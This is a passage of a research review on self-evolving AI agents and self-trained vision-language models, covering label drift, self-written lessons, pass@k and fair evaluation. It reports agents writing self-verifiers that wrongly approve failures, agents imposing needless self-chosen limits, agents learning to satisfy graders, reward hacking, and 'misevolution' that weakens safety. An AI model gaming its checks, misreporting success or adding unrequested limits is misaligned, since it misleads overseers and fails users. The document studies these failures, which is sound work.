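Scores fell on three of the four benchmarks after the fifth or sixth round, while the WeMath score was highest in the eighth. The drop on V* from 78.5 to 72.3 amounts to 12 questions, because the benchmark has only 191. Judging by the scores, this run used the 7B model, which started at 72.7 on V*, 17.1 on TIR-Bench and 31.9 on WeMath. Its eighth-round scores on all three were still higher.

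Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, checked the labels and agreed with 68.5% of them in the first round, 67.1% in the fourth, 58.7% in the fifth and 43.6% in the eighth. Yang and colleagues blame the decline in performance on this fall in label quality. The explanation is plausible because the timing fits and masking wrong votes prevented collapse in the text experiments behind CARE. However, harder questions could again account for some of the disagreement. Correcting the sixth round's labels and checking whether performance still fell would test the explanation directly.

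### Nine rounds on fixed questions

An older system kept improving for longer. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *ISR-DPO*, trained a seven-billion-parameter video model on 17,000 fixed pairs of videos and instructions. Each round has three steps:

1. The model writes two responses to each instruction and a description of the video, which revises its description from the previous round.
2. Using the video and the description, the same model picks the better response.
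3. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

The judge in this system changes as the policy is trained, yet accuracy on ActivityNet-QA, a video question-answering benchmark, rose from 75.58% in the first round to 81.62% in the fifth and 82.99% in the ninth. Results on the other benchmarks also improved, apart from a temporary dip on one in the seventh round. The first-round model had learned from existing preference data, so the later gains came from eight updates based on the model's own judgments, though the last four added much less than the first four.

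Ahn and colleagues added the description because a self-judge tends to favour long, plausible responses over accurate ones. The model's choices matched people's preferences 75% of the time with the description and 59% without it. Averaged over seven benchmarks, accuracy was 70.2% in the first round, 75.6% after training without any description and 77.0% with the full method. Plain self-judgment therefore produced most of the gain and did not break down over nine rounds, even though its choices were only modestly better than chance.

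The researchers also compared ways of supplying the description. Reusing the first round's description gave an average of 76.2%, and writing a new one from scratch each time gave 75.8%. Reusing it did slightly better than rewriting it on six of the seven benchmarks, but revising the previous description beat both. This is mild evidence that a verifier benefits from changing gradually. The experiment does not compare a frozen judge with one that changes, because the judging model changed in every version.

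ISR-DPO probably stayed stable partly because its questions were fixed. They could not drift toward being confusing or badly posed, as they can in VisPlay, Video-Zero and Marvo. But gains from fixed data can shrink over successive rounds. *RemoteZero* (2026), which trains a geospatial model without labels, reports gains in all six rounds on a fixed dataset, but the sixth added only 0.18 points on validation data and 0.52 on test data. Substantial gains resumed when the researchers added new data.

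Self-training can also plateau when it uses external signals. *OmniVL-Guard Pro* (2026) reports that a tool-using agent for vision-language forensics did not improve significantly in a fifth round. In *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot policy learned from failures recorded while it ran. Its success rate peaked in the second of five rounds, although the bank of failures grew from 3,700 records to 22,700. In later rounds, the rate fluctuated but stayed above that of the starting policy.

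### Softer votes and confidence in images

If rewarding only the most common answer entrenches early mistakes, a softer reward might preserve alternatives for later rounds. *TTRV* (2025), a version of test-time reinforcement learning for vision-language models, rewards each answer in proportion to its frequency.

Suppose eight answers split four, three and one between A, B and C. With a hard vote, GRPO gives each A an advantage of +1 and every other answer −1. With rewards equal to the frequencies, the advantages are about +0.77 for A, −0.26 for B and −2.32 for C. B loses much less probability than it would under a hard vote, so it has a better chance of winning a later one. But A still gains, and a second reward in *TTRV* pushes the model toward its common answers as training proceeds. The method therefore slows sharpening but doesn't reverse it, and it penalizes a correct answer that appears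 only once more than a hard vote would.

EvoLMM's frequency-based reward did not prevent every failure either. When Thawakar and colleagues updated all the model's weights, the answering model overfitted its early biases and the question-writing model sometimes started writing repetitive questions. Training only small add-on weights may have worked better because it limits how far the model can drift.

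Confidence is an even less certain guide for image generators. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (2026) introduces SOLACE, which adds noise to a generated image and rewards the model for recovering that noise. SOLACE improved composition, text rendering and the match between image and prompt. But its confidence measure aligned only weakly with human preferences, and preference scores rose only modestly. SOLACE worked well alongside external rewards, reducing the model's tendency to exploit them.

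*IRIS* (2025) instead rewards lower self-certainty in Janus-Pro, which generates images piece by piece, as a language model generates text. It reports results that match those from training with several external rewards combined. The two methods do not contradict each other, because they measure confidence differently and use different generators, but they show that greater confidence does not always mean a better picture. Under long training, a generator could therefore keep raising its confidence reward after its pictures had stopped improving, or while they were getting worse.

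### Losses outside the target task

Self-training can collapse even when the reward is correct. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained text models to solve competitive programming problems, with an outside grader marking each program as right or wrong. In one run, Qwen-2.5-7B's success rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. The training problems came from the same distribution throughout, so a switch to new tasks cannot explain the fall.

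Lin also ran chains of ten 20-step campaigns, with each campaign starting from the previous one's model. With REINFORCE, a simple method that makes rewarded answers more likely, the 7B model finished at 11.8% on average. Stopping each campaign near its peak and continuing from the best checkpoint raised this to 22.2%. With GRPO and no early stopping, the model finished at 20.7%. Both training methods still lost about 17 points between the peak and the end of a typical campaign. Penalties that kept the weights or outputs close to earlier ones did not prevent the collapse.

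These results complicate the case against internal signals, because training was unstable even when grading was based on real programs. Researchers should also test skills that the reward does not measure, because Lin found that gains on the training problems did not carry over to a harder set or to problems in other languages with any of the training methods used.

Multimodal systems face similar trade-offs. *ABot-ER* (2026), which develops a model for reasoning about physical tasks, describes its rounds as a series of trade-offs between new and old abilities. The comparison is loose because training budgets varied by a factor of about ten and most rounds restarted from the pretrained model. Forgetting can occur even with correct labels, as it did in RSI's chart-drawing model.

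Self-evolution can also make agents less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" for self-evolution that departs from its intended course and causes undesirable or harmful outcomes. In its experiments, agents' safety alignment weakened as they accumulated memories, and agents introduced security vulnerabilities when they created and reused tools. Misevolution affected even agents built on Gemini-2.5-Pro, a leading model at the time. A benchmark of chart questions would not detect either change, so a multi-round study also needs to test whether the agent still refuses harmful requests and writes secure tools.

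### How much of the text collapse carries over

The number of rounds is a poor measure of how long a model has trained. Marvo's published settings use 20 solver updates per round and 64 questions per update, so eight rounds total about 10,000 questions. In the text experiments on majority voting, models collapsed after roughly 12,000 to 68,000 questions, depending on the settings. Marvo therefore stopped near the point where the earliest of these collapses occurred. EvoLMM's main run covered only 6,000 questions.

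ISR-DPO made about 136,000 comparisons over its eight self-judged updates, and its benchmark scores were still rising. This shows that a multimodal model can learn from its own judgments for many rounds without collapsing, even though the judge changes as the model is updated. However, ISR-DPO used a different training method from VisPlay and Marvo and began with existing preference data, so its success does not show that they would remain stable for as long.

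None of these multimodal runs showed the fall to nearly zero seen in text. Among those that relied on the model's own labels, Marvo came closest, with a modest decline. VRE did collapse, but its reward came from answer keys. Like Lin's result, this suggests that the optimisation itself, rather than wrong labels, causes some collapses.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that self-improvement is stronger when the evaluator is stronger, with formal verifiers ranked highest and a model's own assessment lowest. The multimodal results fit that ranking only loosely, but they support the narrower claim that gains from internal signals usually shrink within a few rounds and sometimes reverse, especially when the model also writes its own questions. Most of this evidence comes from models that answer questions about images and videos.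 It is much weaker evidence about agents that train on their own verdicts while operating a shop or a robot arm, where one early mistake can change everything the agent sees afterwards.

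## Do lessons an agent writes for itself correct errors or preserve them?

An agent can also evolve while its weights stay fixed. After an attempt, it reviews the trajectory and writes a lesson, which can be advice, a shortcut that combines several clicks, or code. It stores the lesson with a description of when it applies. When a similar task comes up, a retrieval step adds the lesson to the model's prompt or lets the agent call the code.

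A training update usually shifts the model's probabilities a little, whereas a written lesson, good or bad, can completely change what the agent does after a single incident.

### Two lessons from one purchase

Suppose that in one review of the transparent-case purchase, the agent writes the lesson "look at the photo before paying". In another, it wrongly blames the sorting and writes "do not sort by price, because the cheapest results are the wrong kind of product".

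The next user wants the cheapest opaque shower curtain. With the photo lesson, the agent sees that the first curtain is clear and moves on to the second. With the sorting lesson, it browses unsorted results and buys an opaque curtain that isn't the cheapest. A judge that checks only whether the curtain is opaque will approve this purchase, which then counts as a success for the bad lesson.

A third user wants the cheapest phone charger. The photo lesson adds one unnecessary step. The sorting lesson makes the agent miss the cheapest charger, which it would have found without any lesson.

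The effect of a lesson $\ell$ on the agent's average success rate is

$$\Delta(\ell) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\rho_\ell(x)\,\big(s_\ell(x) - s_0(x)\big)\big],$$

where $\rho_\ell(x)$ is the probability that the agent retrieves the lesson on task $x$, and $s_\ell(x)$ and $s_0(x)$ are its success rates with and without it. If the agent retrieves the sorting lesson on half its tasks, and its success rate on those falls from 40% to 30%, the average loss is 5 points for as long as the lesson stays in memory. Even a true lesson can have a negative effect, if the agent retrieves it on the wrong tasks or applies it badly.

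### Gains without training

*Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoSkill-GUI, a system for agents that operate phones and desktop computers. Each skill is a folder of small files, including a plan, alternative ways to find each button, rules for recovering from pop-ups, and notes on past failures. The agent can edit these files while it works. After a failed attempt, the same model critiques the attempt in a separate session, where it sees the request, screenshots and actions but not the skill or the agent's reasoning. The agent then revises the files and tries again, up to three attempts in total.

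On MobileWorld, a benchmark of long phone tasks, Qwen3.6-Plus completed 69.5% of tasks with this system. With three independent attempts and no skills, it completed 62.8% and used slightly more tokens, so extra attempts alone do not explain the gain. The percentages correspond to a set of 105 tasks, so the 6.7-point lead is a difference of seven tasks.

The critic's restricted view seems to matter, because without it success fell to 61.0%, below the rate for three plain attempts. Chen and colleagues suggest that a critic with the fuller view inherits the agent's mistaken plan. Self-grounded verification, which has the model state its standard before it sees the attempt, improved judges of web tasks for a similar reason.

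Retrieval matters at least as much. The system reuses a skill only if the skill's description matches the new request with a score of at least 0.6. Lowering this threshold to 0.4 let in loosely related skills, which removed most of the benefit. Success fell to 55.2%, close to the 53.3% that the model achieved in a single attempt without skills.

Chen and colleagues also built a library from 87 tasks and tried it on 30 others. The agent completed 22 of them, compared with 12 when it had three attempts at each task without skills. But the gain was about the same whether the agent retrieved an old skill (12 of 16 tasks instead of 7) or had to write a new one because the library contained nothing relevant (10 of 14 instead of 5). The test is good evidence for writing and revising skills, but weaker evidence that old lessons help with new tasks.

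EpiCon tests reuse more cleanly because it freezes its bank of lessons and allows only one attempt per question. Its tasks are documents, charts, mathematics and visual puzzles, so its results provide little evidence about operating a screen. Average gains ranged from 1.7 to 4.9 points, but individual results varied widely. In one configuration, memory raised the score on MATH-Vision, a set of visual mathematics problems, from 20.4 to 45.2, but lowered the score on MP-DocVQA, which asks about long documents, from 79.5 to 66.1. The MP-DocVQA score recovered to 80.3 after a second agent system worked with the bank and added lessons from another 1,000 questions.

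Whether EpiCon's lessons helped or hurt also depended on how the system stored them. Zeng and colleagues compared a tree, which groups and summarises related lessons, with a flat list drawn from the same source questions. On ParseBench, a test of reading documents, the agent scored 57.1 without memory, 67.3 with the tree and 52.2 with the flat list.

EpiCon also relied on outside feedback. To train the small model that writes the notes, the researchers reran the task with each proposed note and checked the new attempt against reference answers. They kept a note only if it turned a failure into a success or preserved a success in fewer words.

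### Wrong diagnoses and faulty shortcuts

EvoSkill-GUI has no such filter on its lessons. Chen and colleagues checked 143 of the critic's judgments by hand, covering 56 failed tasks, and found that 28 of the judgments, about one in five, were wrong. In at least four cases the critic marked a failure as a success, which ended the revisions early.

A wrong diagnosis does not always lead to a harmful lesson, because the agent may ignore it or the next attempt may show that it is wrong. But the researchers acknowledge that no component can block a harmful edit. If every attempt fails, the algorithm as published also saves the final revision without running it.

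One of the paper's success stories shows how hard it can be to tell what a lesson contributed. An agent had to add up the prices of the three most expensive items in a cart of 20. It looked at only part of the cart and answered 2,657. The critic correctly diagnosed an incomplete scan, and the agent rewrote its plan but gave the same wrong answer again. It then stored a note about the failure, and on the third attempt it gave the correct total, 13,186, in 11 steps instead of 25 or more. The note printed in the paper includes that total, so the agent may have learned to scan the whole cart, or it may have copied the answer, which would be wrong if the cart changed.

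Shortcuts and code can preserve an error more exactly than advice does, because the agent runs them as written. In *Mobile-Agent-E* (2025), Wang, Xu and colleagues describe a phone agent that saves tips and shortcuts. One shortcut, meant to switch to another app and search there, left out the tap that opens the app. The agent also sometimes misread the phone's screen and used a correct shortcut in the wrong place.

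### A faulty verifier that later sessions inherited

A faulty lesson does more damage when it is a test of success. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents that write control programs for robots and carry a library of code and notes from task to task. In one setting, the agents practised in simulation without an outside judge, so they had to write their own tests.

In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote a check for whether the robot had placed an object correctly. It calibrated the check on 16 attempts, only three of which were failures. Nothing moved in those three, so a rule that only detected movement could have separated them from the successes. The check later approved 699 attempts, and 91% of those approvals were wrong. Because the agent also used the check to decide when to stop, 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. The agent saved the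 check's verdict in memory as a fact, and every later session inherited it.

This run finished with a success rate of 4.6%, while two runs with the same setup but without this verifier reached 15.5% and 23.6%. Three runs are too few to measure how much harm the verifier did, because identical setups in this study often finished far apart, in one case by 20.9 points. The stronger evidence of harm is that the researchers could trace the chain of events in hundreds of attempts that stopped too early. Agreement bias is harmful even in a judge that marks one attempt at a time, and here a similar error affected all of the agent's later practice.

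Saved lessons can also be too cautious. The researchers examined 116 failed or partly successful test attempts on real two-armed robots. In 87 of them, the control program had stopped at a limit, rule or motion that the agent itself had chosen, typically after one incident during practice. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, had set the arm's reach at 0.49 metres, and the program failed on the two test scenes beyond that limit. Tilting the gripper by 15 degrees extends the reach to 0.56 metres.

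Practice could not have corrected that rule, because the agent reset the scenes itself. When it scrambled the letters for a spelling task, it never left a letter more than 0.48 metres from an arm. An agent that chooses its own practice may never encounter a case that shows its lesson is wrong.

### Different libraries and different readers

Libraries helped most agents in the SEAR study. Kimi-k3's success rate on RoboLab, a set of 105 simulated tasks in cluttered scenes, rose from 30.1% to 51.9% with its own library. In one of these tasks, its program without a library failed all ten tests because the gripper's fingers landed on top of a banana. With a grasping routine saved from an earlier task, it passed all ten.

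GPT-5.6-sol, by contrast, did worse with its own library, scoring 42.4% compared with 46.9% without one. Scores varied too little between repeated runs to easily explain the drop. It did better with libraries from other models, scoring 55.7% with Kimi-k3's and 60.6% with Claude Opus 5's.

The same model used each library, so the difference came from the libraries' contents. Kimi-k3 had saved general routines for gripping and aligning. GPT-5.6-sol had mostly saved recipes for locating objects, and it kept adjusting old thresholds after they had failed in new scenes. This suggests that GPT-5.6-sol could use good lessons but did not write them itself. But the experiment used only one selected library from each donor model, and another from the same donor might help less.

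The model that reads the lessons matters too. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *WebCoach*, gave web agents a memory of past browsing sessions. A small language model, the coach, compares the current session with the five most similar past ones and adds advice if it expects trouble or knows a faster route. The agents attempted 643 tasks on live websites, with these success rates:

| Agent's model | No memory | Memory of its own sessions | Frozen memory of GPT-4o's sessions |
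|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.8% | 31.1% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 49.5% | 57.1% | 56.5% |
| Skywork-38B | 47.3% | 61.4% | 57.4% |

When each agent uses its own memory, the model that writes the lessons and the model that reads them both vary. In the last column, all three agents had the same memory and the same coach, so only the reader varies. The two larger models gained 7.0 and 10.1 points, while the smallest lost 3.7. That loss could be due to chance, but the smallest model clearly did not share in the gains. The success rates came from the agent framework's own evaluator, which may count some failures as successes.

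A model can also be too strong to benefit much from a library. Across 25 pairings of a model with a family of robot tasks, Wang and colleagues found that a library gave an average gain of 12.0 points when the model succeeded 30 to 80% of the time without one. The gain was 3.0 points below that range, where models rarely reused what they had saved, and 0.9 points above it, where they had little room to improve.

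### Deciding which lessons to keep

The simplest rule is to accept every lesson. *Scale and Selection* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests this rule on a coding agent that controls a simulated robot through screenshots. In each round, a second agent reads the records of a batch of attempts and makes one change to the first agent's prompts, tools or control rules. The study compares always keeping the change with keeping it only if the agent then completes more cases from a fixed set than the best version so far.

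| Cases per round | Success on those cases when every change stays | Success on new tasks after 30 rounds of testing each change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% → 0% in 20 rounds | 47% |
| 10 | 30% → 10% in 20 rounds | 54% |
| 20 | 40% → 15% in 20 rounds | 51% |
| 100 | 42% → 38% in 10 rounds | 67% |

Testing each change raised success on the new tasks from 51% for the original version to 67%, but only with 100 cases per round. With five cases per round, the final version did worse than the original.

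The drop from 40% to 0% is based on only five cases, with successes falling from two to none. The decline was much smaller with 100 cases. The researchers did not test the accept-everything versions on the new tasks, so the two result columns don't allow a direct comparison of the rules. The results do show that unfiltered changes did not add up to progress in any of the four runs.

A test with few cases can easily miss a harmful change. Suppose a change lowers the agent's true success rate from 40% to 30%, and the outcomes are independent. The worse version will still score higher about 25% of the time in a test with five cases, and about 6% of the time with 100 cases. Over 30 rounds, a 25% chance of accepting each harmful change could let several through.

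Even the larger tests were an imperfect way to tell good changes from bad ones. Wei and colleagues ran 20 revised versions from all four campaigns on the new tasks. The versions that had passed the test averaged 54.0%, compared with 50.9% for those that had failed it.

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) reports a worse result for agents that choose between skills after one or two runs. Tests that ran the skills picked the better of two 49.7% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Harmful skills made up 30.5% of the candidates and 62.1% of those accepted, though the second figure is uncertain enough that selection may have been no worse than chance. A single noisy run of a lesson provides very little outside evidence.

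A rule based on the total score has a second weakness, which *SAGE* (2026) points out along with the problem of noise: it ignores which tasks a change fixes and which it breaks. *GRASP* (2026) addresses this with a test set drawn equally from tasks that the agent had failed and tasks that it had passed. It accepts a change $c$ only if

$$\big(F(c) - F_0\big) - \big(R(c) - R_0\big) > 0,$$

where $F$ counts the old failures that now succeed, $R$ counts the old successes that now fail, and $F_0$ and $R_0$ are the same counts from a fresh run of the current library. This inequality alone would still admit a change that fixes four tasks and breaks three. *GRASP* therefore also limits the number of broken tasks, and if a winning change breaks anything, it asks for a narrower version. *StraTune* (2026) guards against lucky scores instead, by requiring a saved candidate to pass on two separate sets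 of tasks.

When lessons are written as code, a program can at least check that they run. *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) has a web agent turn procedures it has practised into Python functions, run them on test inputs and debug them. This would catch a function that looks for a button that no longer exists, but it could miss one that runs without errors and wrongly buys a transparent case, depending on what the test counts as success.

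Tests that a model writes can also reject good work. In *CoEvoSkills* (2026), an agent calculated a planet's orbital period as 3.24156 days. A model-written verifier had used a cruder method and got 3.24158 days, so it rejected the more accurate answer. A disagreement between a verifier and an agent doesn't by itself show which of them is wrong.

### Testing lessons for harm

An outside test should check the result itself. For the sorting lesson, this means looking up the purchased item's price and material in the shop's database, since a judge shown only an opaque curtain would miss the overpayment. The test should also include tasks the agent could already do, such as buying the cheapest charger, because a lesson that seemed to help can make the agent worse at them.

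A lesson should be tested with the same model and retrieval method that the agent will use later. WebCoach's smallest agent did not benefit from advice that helped the larger ones, and a looser retrieval threshold nearly erased EvoSkill-GUI's gains. A lesson that passes may also stop being true when a website changes, so the library should record where each lesson came from and when to test it again.

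How often self-approved lessons do harm is still unknown. The EvoSkill-GUI audit counts wrong diagnoses rather than harmful lessons, and the SEAR study examines one bad verifier but doesn't estimate how common such verifiers are. The 30.5% figure in *The Resolution Hypothesis* is the closest available estimate, but it covers all candidate skills, including those an agent might have rejected.

Researchers could test this on a random sample of lessons that agents had approved on their own. For each lesson, they would run the agent with and without it on the mix of tasks where the agent would retrieve it, and score the results from the environment's recorded state. This would give an estimate of $\Delta(\ell)$ for each lesson, and from those estimates, the share of lessons that do harm and the size of the losses.

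Reliably estimating the effect of a single lesson would take hundreds of attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30% at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 360 attempts with the lesson and 360 without it. Estimating the average effect of many lessons takes far fewer attempts per lesson. Researchers could also have three copies of the same agent build libraries over a long series of tasks, with one keeping the lessons it approves, one keeping lessons that pass an outside test, and one keeping the same number at random. If the self-approved library did no better than the random one, the agent's approval would not be helping it choose useful lessons.

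## Are the gains new ability or better use of old ability?

Even if an agent's gains last, it may only be doing more often what it could already do. Suppose the shopping agent buys the right phone case in 2 of 10 attempts before training and in 9 of 10 afterwards. It could already do the task, and training made it reliable. Now suppose the agent fails in all 1,000 attempts to design a custom case in an online editor before training, but succeeds about half the time afterwards. Better use of an old ability is a much less plausible explanation for that change.

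The two cases are hard to tell apart because a run of failures never proves that a task was out of reach. An agent with a true success rate of 0.3% would fail 1,000 times in a row about 5% of the time.

### One attempt and many attempts

Researchers separate the two kinds of gain by varying the number of attempts. The measure pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. The measure pass@k is the share of problems on which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If an agent solves a problem with probability $p$ and its attempts are independent,

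$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

For the phone case, pass@1 rises from 0.2 to 0.9, but pass@10 was already 0.89 before training. In practice, researchers draw $n$ attempts, count $c$ successes and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the chance that a random selection of $k$ of those attempts includes a success. Two successes in ten attempts give an estimate of 0.78 for pass@5.

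A user who takes the agent's first result cares about pass@1. A high pass@k shows that the agent can find a solution, but the user benefits only if something identifies the successful attempt. Guessing also inflates pass@k. Ten random answers to a yes-or-no question include the right one 99.9% of the time.

Pass@1 and pass@100 can move in opposite directions. For example, a model might solve five problems 40% of the time and another five 5% of the time. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 doubles from 22.5% to 45%, while pass@100 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

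### Problems lost and gained

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when they compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

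These models learned from answer keys and program tests, so wrong rewards are not the obvious cause of their narrower range. The sharpening theorem of He and colleagues covers internal rewards, but training on correct answers evidently can narrow a model's range too.

On Minerva, training increased both the number of problems the model almost always solved and the number it never solved. On AIME 2024, the original model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

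Some apparent losses in such a comparison will be due to chance. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in a test with 256 attempts. Two tests of an unchanged model would give different results on about 40% of such problems, with as many gains as losses on average. A clear excess of losses over gains is therefore more informative than the number of losses alone.

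For the multimodal test, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems with diagrams and tested it on MathVista and MathVision, leaving out the multiple-choice questions. The original model again solved more problems than the trained model when both had many attempts. They also read the solutions to eight of the hardest problems the models had solved. On seven of them, each model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning, so lucky guesses do not explain the result.

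One objection is that a trained model gives less varied answers, which makes extra attempts less useful. Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of the trained model's sampling until its outputs were as varied as the original's. This helped slightly, but the original still did better. Generating 32 instead of eight responses per question during training also helped only slightly, and they leave open whether much larger training runs would change the outcome.

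The stronger claim, that the trained model's reasoning already existed in the original model, has less support. The original model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but this was tested on only two problems. The claim also needs a limit on the number of attempts, because random text would eventually contain every solution. An improvement from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in two would be a new ability for most purposes.

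Pass@k can detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@k rose at every number of attempts after it learned from reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This training gave it solutions from outside, whereas reinforcement learning could only reward solutions the model had found itself.

All this evidence comes from models that write one response to a question. An agent that operates a shop also receives new information from each page it opens. Yue and colleagues suggest that such interaction may be one of the things their training lacked.

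### Gains from meaningless rewards

Training can raise a score even when the reward contains no information about which answers are correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, rewarding majority-vote answers by 27.1, and rewarding answers known to be wrong by 24.1.

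Random rewards achieved most of the 27.1-point gain that voting produced on this model. Only the remaining 5.7 points are evidence that the model learned anything from the votes themselves, even though the total gain from voting was nearly as large as the gain from using an answer key.

Random rewards should push each token's probability up as often as down. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to clipping, the cap that GRPO places on each update. With a common setting, the update stops pushing a token's probability once it has changed by 20% of its old value. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1. The cap therefore limits downward pushes on likely tokens but not upward ones, which makes the model's common habits more common.

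One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math is reasoning by writing Python code without running it. The share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90% with spurious rewards. Other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, often gained nothing from the same rewards.

Changing the prompt had a similar effect. The same team's post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes a meaningless prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. No weights changed, so the model must have had the ability already. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu conclude that reinforcement learning should at least beat prompting with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

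Researchers disagree about why random rewards improve a model's scores. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the model saw benchmark problems during its original training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise describes a switch from reasoning to memorised answers, and identifies network layers involved in it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the contamination explanation because the problems used in its experiments do not appear in the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. It finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. None of these explanations involves the model learning mathematics from the rewards.

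Most of the multimodal gains from internal signals come from Qwen models too, including those of EvoLMM, V-Zero, MM-Zero and Marvo. VisPlay also trained MiMo-VL-7B, which gained the least of its three models. That is weak evidence by itself, but a run with random rewards would be an easy way to measure how much of each method's gain comes from its reward.

### What a fair test holds equal

An evolving agent usually gets more of everything than the agent it started as, including more tokens, more attempts and more contact with the test. To attribute a gain to self-evolution, researchers need to control for each of these:

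- **Computation.** Both agents should have the same budget of tokens, tool calls and environment steps, and the count should include the cost of writing lessons or training.
- **Attempts.** If the evolving agent can try each task five times, so should the other.
- **A non-evolving baseline.** This is the same agent with its learning switched off. *PAST-Bench*, a benchmark for personal assistants, runs 204 episodes under matched conditions with retained experience turned on and off.
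- **Held-out tasks.** The final test should use tasks from which the agent has not learned.
- **A withheld scorer.** The agent should never receive the verdicts that produce the reported score, because it may learn to satisfy the scorer instead of doing the task.

Few comparisons meet all five conditions. Jiang notes, for example, that V-Zero's comparison with supervised training has no stated matched budget. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) observes that researchers who evolve an agent's written instructions typically report a win on a single benchmark.

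The test tasks must be new because a model can score well on familiar ones by memorising them. Jiang cites a vision-language model that scored 43.6% on MMMU without seeing the images, 17.9 points more than the language model it was built on. Some robot policies scored above 90% on a standard set of simulated tasks but 0% after small changes to those tasks.

Flawed scorers cause similar problems. In one programming experiment that Gupta and Joshi survey, the tests accepted some incorrect programs, which raised the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out problems changed by 0.20. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which studies thousands of attempts to optimise code, treats such gaps as a central failure.

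*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent that writes robot skills can improve its program. The agent may run and fix the program within one working session, or improve it across sessions that inherit earlier versions and their results. The study measures these gains separately and tests the final skills on layouts that no version has seen. If the gains were measured together, ordinary debugging could be mistaken for self-evolution over many rounds.

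### Retries and memory on a phone

*MemGUI-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 phone agents on 128 tasks in 26 Android apps. Most tasks require an agent to remember information, such as prices to compare, between screens or apps. Each agent got up to three attempts per task. Two of the agents had a long-term memory that carried experience from one attempt to the next.

| Agent | Long-term memory | First attempt | Up to three attempts | Up to three attempts, limited tokens |
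|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-S2 | Yes | 27.3% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| M3A | No | 32.8% | 47.7% | 21.9% |
| T3A | No | 22.7% | 42.2% | 13.3% |

Liu and colleagues credit long-term memory with Agent-S2's gain of 21.9 points, but T3A gained 19.5 points and M3A 14.9 from retries alone. The paper also compares failure recovery rates, which are higher when agents recover quickly. It contrasts Agent-S2's rate of 21.5% with rates of 0.8% to 4.4% for agents without long-term memory, but its own results give 20.7% for T3A and 16.3% for M3A.

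Removing Agent-S2's long-term memory is a better test. On a sample of 40 tasks, this lowered its success rate over three attempts from 45.0% to 25.0%. But its first-attempt rate also fell, from 27.5% to 17.5%. Retries therefore added 17.5 points with the memory and 7.5 without it. Only half of the 20-point loss, or four tasks, came from learning less between attempts.

The token limit reverses the ranking. Agent-S2 uses about 42,000 tokens per step, more than three times as many as M3A, and it completed no tasks when every agent had the same token allowance. Its memory may still be worthwhile with a larger budget, but comparing agents by number of attempts doesn't account for the extra tokens.

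M3A's first-attempt success rose from 32.8% to 51.6%, without any learning, when Liu and colleagues let it keep its full conversation history during a task. This was higher than Agent-S2's success rate after three attempts.

The benchmark also doesn't withhold its scorer from the retry loop. The same language-model judge both decides whether an attempt failed and should be retried, and produces the reported score. In human checks of 256 attempts, the judge's precision was 82.5%, so some recorded successes are failures that the judge mistakenly passed, ending the retries early.

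### When agents do not see the score

Two benchmarks, in robotics and media, give some idea of what agents gain without the official verdict. *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PhysRSI-eval, a benchmark of recursive self-improvement (RSI) that gives agents a fixed amount of interaction on 18 simulated robot tasks. It measures first attempts, efficiency and improvement after failure as well as final success, because two agents can reach the same score with very different amounts of interaction.

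According to Jiang, successes in late rounds of PhysRSI-eval fell from 15 of 36 to 5 of 36 when agents worked without the grader. One possible reason is that the grader's verdicts gave the agents useful information they could not get themselves, as the scripts' scores did for Reflexion. Another is that the agents learned to satisfy the grader. Jiang cites another study in which robot agents improved after seeing a simulator's success criteria, but the gains disappeared when the criteria changed slightly. Testing the finished agents under a second, equally valid grader would help distinguish the two explanations.

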